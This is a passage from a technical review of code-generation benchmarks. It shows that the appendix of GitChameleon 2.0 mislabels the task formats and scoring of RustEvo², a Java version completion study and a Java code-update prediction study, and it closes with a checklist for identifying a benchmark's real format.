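The wording of the specification had a larger effect, at least on the one pytest chain where the team varied it. When the specification only stated each problem, Opus 4.7 passed 62.6% of the tests for new behaviour but broke a large number of existing tests. Adding the expected results and constraints raised the pass rate for new behaviour only to 66.1%, but raised precision from 7.8% to 88.1%. Precision here is the number of new-behaviour tests passed divided by the sum of that number and the number of existing tests broken.

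## Three studies whose published labels do not match their tasks

In an appendix to *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra and colleagues compare their benchmark with six others and sort them by whether tasks begin with an instruction or with existing code. The distinction is useful, but three of the six entries don't match the papers they cite, and the version published in July 2026 still contains these errors.

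The three papers are *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *On the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Code Completion Across Programming Language Versions* (Ciniselli, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2024) and *Automatically Recommend Code Updates* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022). Misra and colleagues call the second one JavaVersionGenBench, a name that doesn't appear in the paper. They call the third CodeUpdateEval, after its code repository.

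| Entry | Listed as | Task in the cited paper | Scoring in the cited paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustEvo² | Rust: repair code using compiler errors | Rust: write a function from a request | Tests, plus a check for the required API |
| JavaVersionGenBench | Java: update working code, scored by tests | Java: fill a gap in a method | Text match |
| CodeUpdateEval | Python: update code to a newer library version, scored by tests | Java: predict how a developer revised a method | Text match |

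Of the other three entries, only LibEvolutionEval's is accurate. Misra and colleagues list the deprecated-API study as a repair task, although it mainly tests completion and only its ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt experiments involve repair. They describe CODEMENV's task as generating code for a given environment, but leave out that the model starts from old code.

### RustEvo²: writing a function from a request

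Rust is a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. Liang and colleagues built 588 tasks, each from a recent API change, with 380 changes in Rust's official libraries and 208 in 15 popular libraries by other developers. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a programming request, a reference solution and tests for each change. The request had to describe a problem that calls for the API without naming it, and another model checked that it did. The team started with 684 tasks and kept those whose test programs compiled and ran.

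One of the changes concerns `first_chunk_mut`, a method that returns the first few elements of a list as an array of fixed size. It became an official part of Rust in version 1.77.0, in March 2024. An invented request for it might read: "Write a function that gives access to the first four bytes of `data` so that the caller can change them, or returns nothing if there are fewer than four." Here are an older way to write the function and the new one:

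```rust
// Older way
fn header(data: &mut [u8]) -> Option<&mut [u8; 4]> {
    if data.len() >= 4 {
        Some(unsafe { &mut *(data.as_mut_ptr() as *mut [u8; 4]) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}

// With the new method
fn header(data: &mut [u8]) -> Option<&mut [u8; 4]> {
    data.first_chunk_mut::<4>()
}
```

The word `unsafe` marks code whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the older approach on a task about this method, even though the model's knowledge cutoff was a month after the release. When the prompt described the new method, it used that method.

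The older function in this task still compiles and works, so there is no compiler error to repair. Most of the benchmark is similar, since 403 of its 588 changes are new APIs, changed behaviour or deprecations, which normally leave old code compiling. A benchmark built from compiler errors would miss nearly all of these changes.

The table shows scores by kind of change for ten models from early 2025 or before.

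| Kind of change | Tasks | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly stabilised: an experimental API becomes official | 184 | 65.8% | 58.7–78.3% |
| Changed signature: different parameters or return type | 185 | 58.2% | 32.4–72.4% |
| Changed behaviour: same signature, different effect | 195 | 38.0% | 28.2–47.7% |
| Deprecated | 24 | 40.4% | 20.8–75.0% |

(A summary in the paper gives 67.4% for stabilised APIs and 42.1% for changed behaviour, but the model scores average to the figures above.)

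RustEvo²'s requests don't name the API, but for these scores the prompt also included information about it. The results therefore mostly measure how well models use an API they have just read about, not what they remember. Even with that information, the models failed most of the tasks about changed behaviour. This was the easiest kind of change in GitChameleon 2.0, but it was also the smallest category there, so the RustEvo² figure is probably more reliable. Liang and colleagues write that changed behaviour was the hardest category for every model, but five of the ten did worse on deprecations, though those scores are rough because there were only 24 deprecation tasks.

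In many of the failures, the model had used the required API. Grok 3 used it in 67.2% of its answers but solved only 40.5% of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best score, used it in 78.2% of its answers and solved 65.3% of the tasks.

#### Changes before and after the cutoff

To measure how the models' training dates affect results, Liang and colleagues used 204 tasks from Rust versions released between July and October 2023, and 220 from versions released between September 2024 and January 2025. They treat the first group as coming before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models in this test, and the second as coming after. The table gives average scores.

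| Changes | Without API information | With API information |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoffs | 56.1% | 70.9% |
| After the cutoffs | 32.5% | 41.4% |

Models did much worse on the later changes, and the information helped less there, adding 8.9 points compared with 14.8. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about APIs they already know.

Another possible explanation is that the later tasks are harder. The two groups contain different tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks in each group involve changed behaviour, the hardest large category. If missing knowledge were the whole problem, supplying it should have closed most of the gap, but the gap grew from 23.6 to 29.5 points. If models trained after January 2025 also did worse on the later tasks than on the earlier ones, the difficulty of the tasks would be at least partly responsible.

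Liang and colleagues also tested a search system that finds the API information. It raised the average score of five models on later changes from 34.9% to 48.4%. They estimate that this closes about 60% of the gap between having no information and being given the right information directly. But their scores for direct information come from the whole benchmark, including the easier early changes. On the later changes alone, DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same with the search system (46.5%) as with direct information (46.4%).

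A separate comparison used 50 tasks on changed APIs and 50 on stable ones, all built the same way and with API information in the prompt. The ten models averaged 54.6% on the changed APIs and 72.2% on the stable ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. LibEvoBench also found lower scores on changed APIs for completion and recall tasks in Python.

### "JavaVersionGenBench": filling gaps in Java methods

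Ciniselli and colleagues studied code completion. They trained CodeT5, a small model that Salesforce researchers released in 2021, on methods from projects that use Java 8. They then tested it on nine versions of the language, from Java 2 (1998) to Java 17 (2021).

The test methods had one of three kinds of gap: the last three to ten tokens of a statement, a construct such as the condition of a loop, or a block of up to three statements. In one example, the model has to fill the gap in `for(________)` with `int i=0; i<dict.size(); i++`. The model never gets a version number or an instruction to update anything, and the surrounding code already belongs to the version being tested.

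The main score is exact match, so an equivalent answer that ended in `++i` would count as wrong. A secondary score uses a variant of BLEU that ignores very common runs of words.

The model did best on Java 8, where it filled up to 70% of the shortest gaps exactly. Its scores were 11 to 37 percentage points lower on the other versions, and generally lowest on those furthest from Java 8. Ciniselli and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the language.

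New APIs can explain very little of that drop, because they appear in fewer than 1% of the test items. Scores tended to be lower on those items, but each test set had only about 43 of them, too few for a firm conclusion. New APIs can't explain the drop on older versions, since code written for Java 5 can't use a method added in Java 9.

A simpler explanation is that the model had already trained on code from the Java 8 projects. Ciniselli and colleagues divided the Java 8 methods at random between training and testing, so methods from the same project could end up in both. The tests for other versions came from other projects, with their own names and coding habits. The results of extra training also support this explanation. After five more rounds of training on about 1,500 Java 2 methods, the model variant without general pre-training filled 33% of the Java 2 blocks correctly, up from 3%.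 Training on so few methods seems more likely to teach a model the habits of a few projects than the rules of a language version. The study is still useful evidence that completion gets worse on unfamiliar code, but it can't show how much of the decline comes from the Java version.

### "CodeUpdateEval": predicting a developer's revision

In the title of *Automatically Recommend Code Updates*, "update" means almost any revision of a method. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the Liu teams above) collected 209,346 before-and-after pairs of Java methods from 3,195 Android apps. They also used 57,612 pairs from code reviews in the Android, Google and Ovirt software projects. The model gets the old method and has to produce the new one.

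In one pair, the method before the change is:

```java
public final void release() { native_release(); }
```

After the change it is:

```java
public final void release() { native_release(); mFaceDetectionRunning = false; }
```

Nothing in the first version shows that the developer wanted to record that face detection had stopped. The prompt has no error message, target version or description of the change, so even an excellent programmer would have to guess. In library updating, the version number at least limits the possible right answers.

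Some revisions do follow an API change. In several methods from one repository, `android.os` became `android.system` because classes had moved to another package. CodeT5 made this replacement in 28 test methods and was right every time. The same replacement accounts for 2.2% of the training examples for that dataset, so the model had many examples to learn from.

Liu and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it matches the developer's method exactly. They also report BLEU and a variant for code, and check whether the output has valid syntax, but they don't run any tests. The models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. With a random split of the data, the best model got about 37% of the short Android app methods right. When the models were trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, CodeT5 fell from 29% to 6% on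 those methods, and scores on the three code-review datasets fell to around 1%.

Random splits are easier because developers often make the same edit many times, so an edit in the test data may also appear in the training data. In the random split of the app data, CodeT5 got 46.2% of the methods right when the same edit had appeared in training, and 9.9% when it hadn't. Scores were also 81% to 98% lower, in relative terms, on projects the models hadn't seen. CodeT5 was one of those models, which is another reason to suspect that familiar projects helped it in the Java version study.

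The models often returned the method unchanged. With the data split by date, CodeT5+, a later version of CodeT5, did this for 91.7% of the methods from Android's code reviews. Text similarity scores hide this kind of failure, as they did in CodeSync's correction task. With the Android data split randomly, CodeT5 matched only 20.9% of the revisions but scored 0.86 out of 1 on BLEU.

### What goes wrong when a reader trusts the label

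RustEvo² and GitChameleon 2.0 both ask for new code from an instruction, but a reader going by the appendix might mistake RustEvo² for a repair test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.3% on RustEvo² and 48.8% on GitChameleon 2.0, so that reader might conclude that it is better at repairing code than at writing it. The gap comes from other differences, including the programming language, the tasks and the API information that only the RustEvo² prompt contained. When Misra and colleagues added retrieved documentation to the GitChameleon 2.0 prompts, the same model scored 56.1%, which removes almost half of the gap.

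The scoring labels cause a different mistake. The 37% that Liu and colleagues report is the share of updates that match one developer's text, but a reader who thinks they ran tests would take it as the share that work. Some of the updates that don't match may work too. Likewise, a score near 1% on later changes may reflect how hard it is to guess a developer's intentions more than whether the model can write working Java.

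Wrong labels can also hide a gap in the research. Two papers, one on Python and one on Java, are labelled as updating code to a newer version with tests, but neither does this. MigrationBench comes much closer for Java. Someone planning a new benchmark might rely on the labels and decide that both languages were already covered.

A benchmark's own description isn't always reliable either. *GitChameleon 2.0* describes its tasks as "code completion problems" in its abstract, as did the 2025 preprint, but its appendix has "fundamentally an instruction-based benchmark". Both descriptions have some basis, because the model gets a written problem and a few lines of starter code to complete. Someone searching for completion benchmarks could easily group it with LibEvolutionEval. "Instruction-based" is the better label because of the written problem, except in the experiment that removes that problem.

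### A checklist for finding the real format

Three things usually determine what a benchmark tests. They often appear in a paper's appendix, and if they don't, readers can look for them in the published dataset.

1. **One full prompt.** Look for a description, working code, failing code, an error message or a gap, and note any documentation added to the task. If the study used several prompts, read the one behind the score you want to use. The DepRepair tasks, for example, are closer to updating than to repair.
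2. **The expected output.** It may be a few tokens, a new function, a revised method or a patch to a whole project. This is what gives away VersiCode's block-level "completion" as a writing task.
3. **The scoring rule.** Find out whether the designers ran the code or compared its text with a reference. If they ran it, check whether the tests also require a particular API. In RustEvo², a working function can fail the API check because it does the job in the older way.
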